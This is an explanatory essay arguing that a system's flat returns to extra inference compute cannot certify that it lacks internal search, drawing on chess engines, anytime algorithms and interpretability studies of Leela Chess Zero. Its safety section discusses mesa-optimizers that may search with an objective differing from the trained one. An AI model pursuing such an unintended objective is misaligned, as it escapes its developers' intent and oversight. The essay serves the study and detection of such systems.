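# Why flat returns to added inference compute cannot certify the absence of internal search

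## Search, learned policies and the argument from flat returns

In artificial intelligence, *search* is a process that generates several candidate actions or plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and picks among them. The standard example is a chess engine that tries out thousands of continuations before it moves. Programmers wrote the engine's search by hand, so we know it is there. It is harder to tell whether a neural network searches, because training adjusts millions of numerical weights until the outputs are right, and the finished weights aren't labeled by function. A network may perform *internal search*, meaning search inside its own activations (the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output), with no search program around it. It may equally well have learned a large stock of good responses, which it produces without comparing alternatives.

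A tester can look for evidence of search without examining the network's internals by giving the system more computation and measuring whether its answers improve. The computation a system uses to produce one answer after training is its *inference compute*, and any quantity a tester can raise to supply more of it is a *compute setting*. If raising a compute setting produces no measurable improvement, the system shows *flat returns*. This result does not establish that the system doesn't search, because that conclusion assumes that a system that searches would use the extra computation to look further and answer better, while one that only responds would not.

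### Chess with and without search

A *policy* is a learned function from a situation to an action, or to a distribution over actions. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, built one into AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. Its network f, with weights θ, maps a board position s to a pair:

(**p**, v) = f_θ(s)

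Here **p** gives a probability for each move and v estimates the outcome of the game. A single pass through the network produces both. A player who takes the most probable move in **p** is using a policy without a search program.

AlphaZero itself combines the network with a Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation starts from the current position and moves down a tree of possible continuations, favoring moves that it has rarely visited, to which **p** assigns a high probability and that have led to good values so far. At the edge of the tree, the network evaluates the new position, and the program includes that value in the running average for every move on the path. After a fixed number of simulations, the program converts the visit counts at the root into a new distribution over moves, **π**, and uses it to choose a move. The candidate moves, their predicted outcomes and the choice among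 them are all explicit in this procedure.

AlphaZero is much stronger with search than with its policy network alone. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports a tournament with players rated in Elo, a scale on which a 200-point lead predicts about three-quarters of the available score. AlphaZero's policy network alone was rated 1777, and the full program, with 400 simulations per move, was rated 2470. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine of the same design, was rated 2292 without search and 2858 with it.

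A policy can nevertheless absorb a good deal of what a search finds. *Distillation* means training a policy to reproduce the outputs of a slower process, and AlphaZero does this throughout its training. Its loss function, with z as the actual result of the game, is

l = (z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖²

For a given **π**, the middle term is smallest when **p** equals **π**, so each update pulls the one-pass policy towards the search's move probabilities. The improved policy then guides the next search. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, similarly trained a network on the board game Hex. Their expert was a tree search with 10,000 simulations per move. The distilled network, which ran no simulations, won 87 of 162 games against the tree search.

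Ruoss and colleagues took the idea to an extreme in chess. They had Stockfish 16, the strongest conventional engine at the time, spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in every position from 10 million human games. They then trained a transformer (the type of network behind modern language models) with 270 million parameters and 16 layers on the resulting 15.3 billion evaluations. To play, the program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the move with the highest predicted chance of winning. No search program runs, except that Stockfish breaks ties in positions that are already won. The program reached 2895 Elo in blitz against humans on the website Lichess, a grandmaster's level, but finished about 400 Elo points below Stockfish in a tournament that included both.

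Those 16 layers must do more than recall stored positions, since almost every game soon reaches a position that the network never met in training. They may carry out a compressed tree search, or they may detect patterns that correlate with what a tree search would have found. A middle possibility is *look-ahead*, in which a network represents future steps and uses them to choose the present one. Look-ahead is weaker than search because it requires only a single line of play. Distillation trains the network to match outputs but doesn't determine the method it uses, so a high rating is consistent with all three possibilities.

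With an explicit search, by contrast, strength depends visibly on the compute setting. Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, trained a language model on game data and then used it inside a Monte Carlo tree search. They estimated its chess rating at several settings:

| Simulations per move | Estimated Elo |
|---|---|
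| none | 2923 |
| 100 | 2988 |
| 250 | 3088 |
| 500 | 3131 |
| 1,000 | 3157 |
| 2,000 | 3209 |

Going from 100 to 2,000 simulations adds 221 points, or roughly 50 per doubling. The returns diminish but remain positive. Most people have this pattern in mind when they expect a searching system to improve with more time. Monte Carlo tree search is an *anytime algorithm*, which means that a user can stop it at any moment and that its answer tends to improve with running time. Language models that reason in text before answering also improve with more compute, though less regularly. *Inference Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) reports that models trained to use more inference compute did better on every task studied, but the gains varied between tasks and shrank as the problems became more complex. The gain from added compute evidently depends on the problems as well as on the system.

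### Why it matters whether a network searches

Whether a system searches internally matters for AI safety, for a reason that goes back to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an *optimizer* as a system that searches internally through a space of possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function that the system itself explicitly represents. Because the definition concerns internal structure, behaviour does not settle whether a system is an optimizer. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle very reliably because a human designer optimized it, but it runs no optimization algorithm itself.

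Training a network is itself a search through possible weights. Hubinger and colleagues call the training algorithm the *base optimizer*, and if it produces a network that is also an optimizer, they call that network a *mesa-optimizer*. One concern is that a network might run a powerful optimization procedure that its developers never intended. Another is that the objective it searches with might differ from the one that training rewarded. Their example is an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where all the doors are red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward throughout training, so if the agent is later placed among blue doors and other red objects, it may navigate just as competently to the wrong thing.

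Why would training produce search when nobody asked for it? Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model. Suppose that an environment contains N different kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. Training has a total optimization power P to spend. It can spend some of it, f(x), on building a network that does x bits of optimization for itself at run time, and must spread the remainder over all N situations. The optimization that reaches each situation is then

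(P − f(x)) / N + x

Setting the derivative to zero gives f′(x) = N. More run-time search is worth building in until the next bit of it takes N bits of training effort. If the effort needed for each further bit rises with x, a more varied environment therefore favours more search. Chess positions are highly varied. Hubinger and colleagues thought it plausible that, given reasonable limits on computation, a network trained to play chess well without an attached search program would have to learn something like tree search internally. The grandmaster-level network that Ruoss and colleagues trained by distillation is close to that case.

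A proof that a network contains no search would therefore be useful because it would rule out mesa-optimization as defined, although Hubinger and colleagues concede in a footnote that they do not know whether search is necessary for a system to pursue a coherent, unsafe objective. Other researchers would rather find search than exclude it. *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* proposes locating a network's internal search process and its representation of what humans want, then pointing the search at that representation, which requires the network to have a search process. *Searching for Searching for Search* describes the research programme that looks for such a process, but ends in doubt because the whole notion may be too confused to be worth pursuing. Looking inside a large network is slow and uncertain work, so a test that only requires measuring time and performance is appealing.

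### Where the test comes from

The idea that extra time reveals planning comes from *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019). They trained recurrent networks, which apply the same layers repeatedly and carry a state from step to step, on puzzles such as Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. Nothing in the networks' design imitated a planning algorithm. To find out whether planning had emerged anyway, they took what they call a behaviourist approach, listing three properties that a planner should exhibit rather than defining planning by its inner mechanism. A planner should generalize easily across a combinatorial range of situations, learn from relatively little data, and perform better when given more time to think.

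To test for this last property, Guez and colleagues let trained agents idle for up to ten steps before the first move. Their main architecture then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels, while a plainer recurrent network did not improve. They concluded from this gain that the main architecture had one of the "essential properties of a planning algorithm". If the property is essential, a network that lacks it does not plan, but they do not draw that inference. Elsewhere in the same paper they call the property merely "desirable", and they draw no conclusion about the plainer network's internal computation.

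They also give a reason for not defining planning by its mechanism. If a network learned to imitate a planning process almost perfectly, they ask, should a definition of planning exclude it? The network plans by a behavioural definition, but whether it contains an optimizer remains open under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, which concerns the algorithm. Anyone who uses thinking time to decide whether a network contains an optimizer is applying a behavioural criterion to a structural question it was not designed to answer.

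Later work has treated gains from extra compute as evidence of search. *Pacing Outside the Box*, a FAR AI post, describes a replication of the Sokoban agent. It calls the benefit from extra time "highly suggestive of planning" and presents the agent as an example of a mesa-optimizer. A reader asked whether the network might be using the time for something else, such as more elaborate processing of the current position, as a deeper network without any planning would. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states the expectation behind the inference, which is that if the agent planned by search, it should struggle on certain specially built levels without extra compute and should need more of it as the levels get longer. This paper also uses the prediction as evidence for search in an agent that does benefit from extra compute.

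The second source is a distinction that Beren Millidge draws in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*. A *direct* optimizer works out a solution afresh for each new situation, as a tree search does. An *amortized* optimizer has learned a function from problems to solutions and applies it to each new problem. The name comes from statistics, where collecting examples and fitting the function takes a lot of work, but that work is spread over all later uses, each of which takes little. *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference* (2020) had made the same distinction in more technical terms, between methods that optimize an answer separately for each data point and methods that learn one mapping for all of them.

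Millidge says that direct and amortized optimizers probably scale differently with compute. A direct optimizer can always search its tree more deeply, and with unlimited compute it finds the optimal solution. An amortized optimizer can at best reproduce the distribution of solutions in its training data, and he expects it to follow the power laws familiar from generative models, with sharply diminishing returns. This difference does not let us classify a system as direct if its performance keeps rising with added inference compute and amortized if it levels off, because Millidge is describing two different uses of compute. His claim about direct optimizers concerns the time they spend on a problem, while his power laws concern the compute and data used in training. He does not predict what happens when a finished amortized system runs for longer, and for many of these systems, such as a network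 that makes exactly one pass, running for longer has no obvious meaning.

Millidge also says that the two kinds of optimization can nest, which is how he describes the problem of mesa-optimizers in a second postscript to the essay. He argues that the best way to learn the mapping from problems to solutions may be to solve the problems directly. Training an amortized system would then create a direct optimizer inside it, and people might overestimate how safe the system is. He thinks current architectures make this difficult, because a fixed-length pass with no recurrence or branching is poorly suited to powerful search, but he says he is quite uncertain.

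Neither Guez and colleagues nor Millidge holds that flat returns prove the absence of search, and the inference seems to have no published defender. Yann LeCun, the neural-network pioneer, often draws a similar contrast. According to *What does Yann LeCun think about AGI?*, a summary of one of his talks, he objects that present systems work equally long on easy and hard problems, and thinks they should instead run a search against an objective. He is criticizing their architecture, not proposing a way to diagnose what a given network has learned. The inference from flat returns to the absence of search still deserves examination, because readers are left with it if they combine Guez and colleagues' claims with Millidge's and forget the qualifications.

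### The argument and its four premises

The argument from flat returns is that if the system searched, more inference compute would help; more compute does not help; therefore the system does not search. This is a valid argument by *modus tollens*, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise. Where careful measurement supports the second premise, only the first is left to reject.

The first sentence is not true as it stands. Search alone does not guarantee a gain from more compute. It does so in company with four further assumptions:

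1. The added compute reaches the process that would be searching.
2. That process has something left to gain on the tested problems.
3. The system has learned to turn extra steps into better answers.
4. The measurement can detect the gain.

Write S for "the system searches", A₁ to A₄ for the four assumptions and G for "the tester observes a gain". The defensible version of the first step is then

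(S ∧ A₁ ∧ A₂ ∧ A₃ ∧ A₄) → G

A flat result is not-G, which implies only that at least one item in the bracket is false. To conclude not-S, one must establish all four assumptions independently. Philosophers of science call this the Duhem–Quine problem. An experiment tests a hypothesis together with its auxiliary assumptions, so a failed prediction does not by itself show which of them was wrong.

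The test seems better than it is partly because a positive result confirms most of its assumptions. If extra steps improve play, the compute must have reached something useful, there must have been room to improve, and the measurement must have been fine enough to detect the improvement. One can still ask, as the reader of the FAR AI post did, whether the useful thing was search. A flat result confirms none of the test's assumptions. A tester who has only seen systems improve with thinking time has never had to check them, and may not notice that a conclusion drawn from a flat result depends on them.

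Chess shows how each can fail. The added compute may not reach an internal search. In the table above, raising the number of simulations makes the program call its network more often, but each call stays the same length. If the network compares lines of play within a call, it has the same number of layers to do so at 2,000 simulations as at 100. The curve therefore measures the outer search and gives almost no evidence about an inner one. The distilled network of Ruoss and colleagues is even harder to test this way because it has no compute setting to raise. Ruoss and colleagues trained versions with different numbers of layers but the same number of parameters, and noted that layers might unroll the kind of iterative computation that search involves. Accuracy on chess puzzles was 79.5% with 8 layers, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. Each figure comes from a separately trained network, so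 although together they look like a flat compute curve, they show what training found at each depth and not what one network would do with more time.

Returns can also be flat because a test leaves little room for improvement. Ruoss and colleagues ran Stockfish in two configurations that take about the same time per position. One divides that time equally among the legal moves, and the other can concentrate it on some of them. Both configurations search, and they finished 224 Elo points apart in the tournament. On the 10,000 puzzles, however, they scored 99.8% and 100.0%, because almost nothing was left to solve. Someone who raised Stockfish's thinking time and looked only at those puzzles would therefore see flat returns from a program that does search.

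Hand-written search doesn't need the assumption about learning, because the programmer writes the loop that uses additional simulations, and that loop can run indefinitely. A learned procedure has such a loop only if training produced one. Besides their external tree search, Schultz and colleagues trained a version of the model to write out a whole search tree as text before choosing a move. (They call this internal search, though the tree is visible in the output, unlike search hidden in activations.) The prompt specifies the tree's depth and breadth. In training they varied depth from 1 to 3 and breadth from 2 to 5 so that users could control the search budget. The model produced a tree of the requested shape in 99.6% of 5,980 test positions, and its playing strength rose with the budget. If every training example had shown a tree of the same shape, the model would still have learned to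 search, but training would not have taught it to use a larger budget.

The gains from added search can be small enough to miss. In the Hex experiments of Anthony and colleagues, a plain tree search with twice as many simulations won only 56% of its games against the original. The standard error of a win rate near one half is 0.5/√n over n games, so it takes about 280 games for a gain of six percentage points over an even score to equal two standard errors. In a match of 162 games, the number they played between the distilled network and its teacher, the standard error is nearly four points, and the effect of doubling the search could easily go undetected.

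A defender of the argument might define search to exclude any process that cannot benefit from more compute. The first premise would then be true by definition, but the conclusion would no longer bear on what made the question interesting. A network that generates a few plans within a fixed number of layers, scores them against its own objective and acts on the best is an optimizer in the sense of Hubinger and colleagues, whether or not another layer would help it, and its objective may be the wrong one.

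## Anytime algorithms and fixed-cost inference

AlphaZero's tree search is an anytime algorithm, but many searches are not. Some require a time budget to be set before they start and produce no useful result until they finish. A search inside a fixed number of layers has a budget that never changes, so it is unclear what giving it more computation would mean.

### Searches that can stop at any time

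The term *anytime algorithm* comes from robot planning. Dean and Boddy (1988), in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, imagined a robot that must classify objects on a conveyor belt before they reach the end. Objects arrive at irregular intervals, so the robot has more time for some than for others, and a procedure that always takes ten seconds is useless for an object that passes in five. Dean and Boddy wanted algorithms that a scheduler can suspend and resume with negligible overhead, that return some answer whenever they stop, and whose answers improve with time in a well-behaved way. Zilberstein (1996), in *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems*, surveyed their use in fields such as real-time diagnosis and robot control, where computing the best possible answer is either infeasible or not worth the resources.

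Dean and Boddy describe a procedure by its *performance profile*, which gives the value of its answer as a function of the time spent. The value may rise with diminishing returns, as AlphaZero's does. It may rise steadily up to some time τ and then stay constant. Or it may jump once, a profile that they call *one-shot improvement*:

value after time t = 0 if t < τ, and k if t ≥ τ

Here k is the value of the finished answer. A procedure with this profile shows flat returns everywhere except at τ.

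A small search can have this profile. Suppose a graph has nine nodes and eight one-way edges: S→A, S→B, A→C, B→D, B→E, D→F, F→T and T→G. A program must determine whether S leads to T and, if so, which edge to take first. It keeps a *frontier* of newly reached nodes. In each round it follows every edge out of the frontier, records which first move led to each new node, and makes the new nodes the next frontier. This is breadth-first search, which Korf (1985), in *Depth-First Iterative-Deepening*, calls one of the simplest search algorithms. The program checks where two candidate plans lead, the routes through A and through B, and picks B because only that route reaches T, four edges from S.

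| Round | Nodes first reached | Answer if the program stops here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | no route found |
| 2 | C, D, E | no route found |
| 3 | F | no route found |
| 4 | T | reachable, go to B |
| 5 | G | reachable, go to B |
| 6 | none | reachable, go to B |

The answer changes only once, in round 4, even though the program also needs rounds 1 to 3 to find T. A smoother curve appears only when a tester averages over many problems. If the targets were evenly split among distances of one to six edges, the program would solve r/6 of the problems after r rounds, and its average performance would rise in a straight line.

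Chess programmers had to build in the anytime property. A program can search every line of play to a depth of d moves, but nobody can predict how long that will take. If time runs out before the search finishes, the program may have examined some moves thoroughly and others not at all. Programmers solved this problem in the late 1960s with *iterative deepening*, according to *Memory Functions in Iterative-Deepening Search* (Reinefeld and Marsland, 1991). The program searches to depth 1, then starts again and searches to depth 2, then depth 3, and so on. When time runs out, it plays the best move it has found.

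Starting again repeatedly sounds wasteful, but Korf showed that it usually costs little. If each position has b successors, there are bᵈ positions at depth d. The program generates these once, those at depth d − 1 twice, those at depth d − 2 three times, and so on. The total is

bᵈ + 2bᵈ⁻¹ + 3bᵈ⁻² + … + db < bᵈ / (1 − 1/b)²

With ten successors per position, this is at most about 1.23 times bᵈ. Most of the work is at the deepest level, so the shallow searches add little, but they give the program an early answer to fall back on. A direct search to depth d may compare the same lines of play, with the same evaluation function, as an iterative search that ends at depth d, but only the iterative search is an anytime algorithm.

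### Searches that need a budget in advance

Other algorithms must be given their running time before they start. *Composing Real-Time Systems* (Russell and Zilberstein, 1991) introduced the distinction between these *contract* algorithms and *interruptible* algorithms, which match Dean and Boddy's description. Later papers often call both types anytime algorithms, but here the term covers only interruptible ones. *Optimal Scheduling of Contract Algorithms for Anytime Problem-Solving* (López-Ortiz, Angelopoulos and Hamel, 2014) gives the example of approximation schemes that fill in a large table of partial results. A bigger time budget gives a better approximation, but if the algorithm stops before its budget runs out, the important entries may still be empty and the answer may be useless.

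A contract algorithm has two time curves. One plots the quality of its answer against the time promised in advance, and it normally rises. The other plots quality against time waited under a fixed promise, and it is flat once the algorithm has answered. Suppose that the graph program accepts a budget of n rounds and prints its answer only after the last one. It finds no route with n = 3 and finds B with n = 4. But if n is fixed at 6, it prints nothing for five rounds, answers in the sixth, and gives the same answer however long anyone waits after that. Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues (2002), in *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors*, note that a contract algorithm may have trouble using spare time if the request for an answer comes late. They also say that such algorithms are often more intuitive to design and easier to implement, so a search in this form is not unusual.

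Russell and Zilberstein found a general way to make a contract algorithm interruptible. Run it with a budget of 1 unit of time, start again with 2, then 4, then 8, and keep doubling. On interruption, return the answer from the longest contract that has finished. If the contracts are numbered from 0, contract i has length 2ⁱ and ends at time

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁱ = 2ⁱ⁺¹ − 1

The worst time to interrupt is just before a contract ends, when nearly all its time has gone but its answer is not yet available. Just before contract i + 1 ends, the elapsed time is almost 2ⁱ⁺² − 1, and the longest finished contract has length 2ⁱ. The ratio between them is

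(2ⁱ⁺² − 1) / 2ⁱ = 4 − 1/2ⁱ

This ratio approaches 4 but never reaches it, so at any time t after the first contract ends, the system can return an answer at least as good as the contract algorithm would give with a budget of t/4. In the worst case, the system has spent about half of the elapsed time on the unfinished contract and about a quarter on earlier contracts that a longer one has since replaced.

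If each contract is b times as long as the one before, the worst ratio approaches b²/(b − 1). This is smallest at b = 2, where it equals 4, and it rises to 4.5 at b = 1.5 and b = 3. No schedule on a single processor can achieve a factor below 4, and *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* (Angelopoulos, Bienkowski and colleagues, 2024) shows that only doubling schedules achieve it. In the graph example, the program would run for one round, then two, then four, and find the route after seven rounds in total instead of four.

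The restart loop turns a search that gives one answer at the end into one whose answers improve over time, without changing how each run compares candidates. Rising returns are therefore a property of anytime searches rather than of all searches.

Because the conversion takes so little extra work, almost any competent search program written to play against a clock will be an anytime algorithm. But Dean and Boddy say that one-shot procedures perform well when the time available hardly varies and few other tasks compete for it, because a designer can then tune them to the usual amount. A *fixed-depth network* applies the same number of layers to every input, so it always has the same amount of time. Training rewards it only for a good answer at the last layer, not for a usable one halfway, so if it does search, we should expect the search to be built for that one budget.

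### Six rounds as six layers

The graph search fits easily into such a network. Let x be a list of nine numbers, one for each node, with a 1 for every node reached so far and a 0 for every other node. Let M be a nine-by-nine table of weights that has a 1 wherever an edge leads from one node to another. Then one round of the search is

x(r + 1) = min(1, x(r) + M·x(r))

The product M·x(r) marks every node one edge beyond those already reached, and the minimum caps the counts at 1. An ordinary network layer performs the same kind of step, multiplying by a table of weights and then applying a simple function to each number, so six such layers carry out six rounds. To find the first move as well, the network can keep a separate list for each possible first move and output the move whose list has a 1 for the target.

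Engineers build networks like this deliberately. *Algorithm Unrolling* (Monga, Li and Eldar, 2019) reviews a technique that turns each iteration of an algorithm into one layer, so that one pass through the network is equivalent to running a finite number of iterations. Training can then adjust the weights to improve the result of those few iterations. In the earliest example, a network that unrolled a signal-processing algorithm reached a given level of performance about 20 times faster than an accelerated version of the original.

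The six-layer network does the same computation as the six-round program, but it always runs all six layers, even when the target is one edge away, and produces only one output. Layers 1 to 5 still contain the results of rounds 1 to 5, but a tester who sees only the output gets the last row of the table and has no curve to measure. A researcher could recover the curve by reading the intermediate layers, where T appears after the fourth, and this is roughly how researchers have found evidence of look-ahead in trained chess networks. However, this requires looking inside the network, which the compute test was meant to avoid.

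Finding that a system gains nothing from more compute is thus different from finding that its compute cannot be raised. A flat return means that a tester measured performance at two compute levels and found no difference. A fixed-depth network has only one level, so the test is undefined for it, and its cell in a table of results should be blank, not zero. Someone who read the blank as a zero would wrongly conclude that no fixed-depth network searches, even though the six-layer network above does so by construction.

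A tester usually can't get around this by making the network deeper. Training a deeper version produces a different network, as with Ruoss and colleagues' chess networks of different depths. Running existing layers again makes sense in the hand-built example, because all six layers have the same weights and a seventh application would carry out a seventh round. That round would change no answers, since no shortest route in this graph is longer than five edges. In most trained networks, however, each layer has its own weights, and Monga and colleagues note that unrolled networks often give up weight-sharing too. Such a network has no further step to run, so repeating its last layer alters the network instead of giving its search more time.

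The number of layers limits how much step-by-step search fits into one pass, but the search can advance by more than one edge per layer. Suppose that every node, not just S, stores the set of nodes it can reach within r edges. If each node then merges the sets of all the nodes in its own set, the result contains every node it can reach within 2r edges. The distance doubles at every layer, from one to two to four, and the search finds T after the third step. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, use this kind of doubling to prove that a transformer with k layers, for k ≥ 3, can look ahead 1 + 2ᵏ⁻³ edges as it chooses its next node. With six layers that is nine edges. The construction proves that such networks exist, but not that ordinary training produces them. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) gives some evidence on that point. It reports a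 similar merging of reachable sets in trained transformers, though they had increasing difficulty learning the task as the graphs grew.

### Settings inside and outside the network

A tester can always use more computation with a fixed-depth network by sampling many answers and choosing among them, or by wrapping a tree search around the network. These settings are outside the network because they change how often a surrounding program calls it, and on what inputs, but not the computation within each call. A setting is inside the network if it changes the computation that leads from an input to an output. Examples are extra steps in a recurrent network and *filler tokens*, content-free text placed before a language model's answer to give the model more positions to compute on.

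Whether a setting is inside or outside depends on which system we are asking about. The number of simulations is an inside setting for AlphaZero as a whole but an outside setting for its network. Similarly, when a language model reasons in text before it answers, longer reasoning gives the whole system more computation by adding passes, but doesn't make any single pass deeper. The effect of longer reasoning can therefore help show whether the system searches by writing things out, but it is much weaker evidence of whether a single pass contains a search.

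The returns to a compute setting outside the network depend on the wrapper as well as the network's outputs. Suppose a network must choose between two first moves, and each sampled answer is right with probability 0.4. One wrapper takes 11 samples and follows each proposed route to see whether it reaches the target. It fails only if all 11 samples are wrong, so its success rate is 1 − 0.6¹¹, or 99.6%. Another takes 11 samples and goes with the majority. Because the network is wrong more often than right, the majority is right only about 25% of the time, and more samples make it worse. A wrapper that always takes the network's most probable answer is wrong every time, however many times it repeats the call. The same network can therefore show rising, falling or flat returns depending on the wrapper, and we can calculate all three without assuming anything about how the network arrives at its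 40%.

This holds for every outside test. If the start and target in the nine-node graph can vary, there are 72 possible questions. One network answers them with the unrolled search, while another looks up each correct answer in a table. The two networks give the same output for every possible input.

When both networks run in the same wrapper, with the same budget and the same random numbers, the wrapper's first call is the same because it has not yet received anything from either network. The networks return equal outputs, so the wrapper has the same information in both cases and its second call is also the same. This holds for every later call too, so the final answers match. Since this is true for every budget, both networks produce the same performance curve. The argument also covers networks that output probabilities, provided the probabilities agree. The networks may differ in running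 time, but this doesn't affect the curve if the tester counts calls, and a designer could remove the difference by adding idle layers to the faster network.

The shared curve can be rising or flat. Suppose the wrapper runs a small search, moving outward from S by some number of edges and querying the network on whether T is reachable from any node it finds. With the six-layer network, the answer is already right at zero edges, so the curve is flat. A three-layer network can't detect the path from S to T, so the answer at zero edges is wrong. Moving one edge reaches B, which is three edges from T, and the answer becomes right, so the curve rises. Replacing either network with a table of its answers leaves its curve unchanged. The curve is therefore flat for the six-layer network, which searches internally, and rising for the three-layer network's table, which does no search.

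A real network is very unlikely to be a table, especially if it plays chess well in positions it has never seen. Even in the nine-node example, a table that had to work for any set of edges would need answers for 2⁷² different graphs, about 5 × 10²¹. The evidence against a table is therefore the network's size and its success on new problems, not the returns to extra compute, which would be the same whether or not the network was a table. Ruling out a table also doesn't establish internal search, since the network could be using learned patterns.

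A researcher has to change something inside the two nine-node networks to tell them apart. Deleting one entry from the table changes one answer, while deleting the edge F→T from the weights of the unrolled search changes eight of its 72 answers, because the routes from S, B, D and F to both T and G all use that edge.

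## Chess networks that look ahead in a single pass

Deleting an edge exposes the search in the nine-node network only because we built that search and know where to cut. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) made comparable cuts in Leela Chess Zero's policy network, whose method nobody knew in advance. This network has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it chooses a move in one pass. A bot that uses a slightly smaller Leela network without tree search has reached ratings above 2600 on Lichess.

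### Training on the results of a search

Leela's engine, like AlphaZero, runs a tree search guided by its network, and the network learns to match the share of visits that such a search gives each move. Suppose a search spends 70% of its visits on one move, 20% on another and 10% on a third. Under the policy term of AlphaZero's loss, −**π**ᵀ log **p**, a network that copies these shares has a loss of 0.80. A network that puts 98% on the first move and 1% on each of the others would play the same move, but its loss is 1.40.

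*Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) points out that this loss trains the network to reproduce the breadth of the search by keeping some probability on every move the search seriously considered. The output therefore looks as if the network compared candidate moves, even if it did not.

A network distilled from a search may match the search's output by a different method. In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) studied how networks absorb a slow procedure on a much simpler task than chess. They trained transformers to track the state of a small machine, such as a counter that wraps around, through T steps of input. The transformers first learned to write out every intermediate state, and then the researchers removed the written states from the training data a few at a time. A network can absorb the steps by spreading them over about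 T layers, or it can take a shortcut that combines many steps in parallel and needs only about log T layers. For a fixed number of parameters, wide networks succeeded more often than deep ones, which would be unexpected if the layers were retracing the written steps. Accuracy on unusual inputs also fell as the researchers removed more of the written steps. A chess network might likewise match its teacher on ordinary positions by a method quite unlike tree search.

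### Evidence of look-ahead in Leela

Leela's network is convenient to study because it is a transformer with separate activations for each of the 64 squares. It scores each move using only the final activations of the square the piece leaves and the square it arrives on. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network would also store information about future moves on the squares of those moves.

In one of the paper's puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. Each player's turn counts as a separate move in the paper, so "two turns ahead" means the rook move. If the network looks ahead, information about the rook on h4 should affect its choice of the knight move.

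Most chess positions don't call for calculation, so the researchers filtered heavily. They began with about 900,000 tactical puzzles from Lichess, each with a single winning move and a known best line. They discarded a puzzle as too easy if a much weaker Leela network, with 390,000 parameters, gave more than 10% probability to any of the player's moves. They also required Leela itself to give at least 50% to each of the player's moves, because when Leela fails a puzzle, they can't know which wrong line to look for. Finally, the weak network had to give at least 50% to the opponent's reply, so that the follow-up was predictable in principle. About 22,500 puzzles (2.5%) remained. In 83% of them the opponent captures the piece that has just moved, compared with 47% before filtering, and the effects are stronger in those puzzles.

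Their main tool was *activation patching*. For each puzzle, they found a small change to the board, such as an extra pawn, that cut the probability Leela gave the right move to below 10% but hardly affected the weak network. They ran Leela on both boards, copied the activations of one square at one layer from the altered board into the run on the original, and let the run continue. They then measured how far this lowered the log odds of the right move, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability Leela gave that move.

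The altered square matters most in early layers, and the arrival square of the immediate move matters most in late layers, as expected from the architecture. In the middle layers, the arrival square of the follow-up move also has a large effect. Patching it at layer 10 lowers the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most sensitive of the other squares in each puzzle lowers the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would reduce 50% to 37%.

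The network moves information between squares through *attention heads*. Each head has 4,096 weights, one for every ordered pair of squares. One head in layer 12 often moves information from the square where the follow-up move lands to the square where the immediate move lands, from h4 to g6 in the example. Setting the weight for that pair to zero lowers the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together has a much smaller effect.

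Jenner and colleagues also found 78 heads, out of 360, whose weights follow the legal moves of a knight, bishop or rook. To test whether these heads work out the consequences of the follow-up, they blocked the heads from reading the square where the moved piece lands. In the example, they cut the rook heads off from h4, except for the link to the square the rook came from, so the network could still represent the move but not what the rook attacks afterwards. They ran this test only on puzzles whose best line continues past the follow-up. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

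Finally, they trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a given piece of information from a network's activations. It scores each square y as a possible arrival square for the follow-up:

score(y) = h_yᵀ Uᵀ V h_t

Here h_y is the activation vector on square y, t is the arrival square of the immediate move, and U and V are small matrices learned from 70% of the puzzles. On the remaining 30%, the probe reading the activations after layer 12 picked the right square 92% of the time. The same kind of probe trained on a copy of Leela with random weights reached 15%, so the 92% accuracy must come mostly from what Leela learned in training, not from what the probe learned.

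A probe can read information that the network never uses. In the interview *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner told Filan that he would have been wary of any claim about mechanism based on the probe alone. He considered the interventions more robust, though he said connecting them to look-ahead takes some interpretation. He also said their effects are often large but inconsistent, and some puzzles show none.

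These experiments follow one line of play per puzzle, so in a post about the work, also titled *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner claims only that the network looks ahead, not that it searches. For example, it could examine one promising line and, if that line turned out badly, play a safe move without examining its consequences. He strongly suspects that Leela does sometimes compare several lines, but the paper doesn't show this.

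### Longer lines and rival moves

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) repeated the experiments on the same Leela network with longer puzzles. Cruz also counts both players' moves, so "seven moves ahead" means the player's own fourth move. A probe can still predict that move's arrival square better from this network than from a random one, but its accuracy is low, and Cruz puts the limit of Leela's look-ahead at about this point. The head in layer 12 also carries information back from the player's third move.

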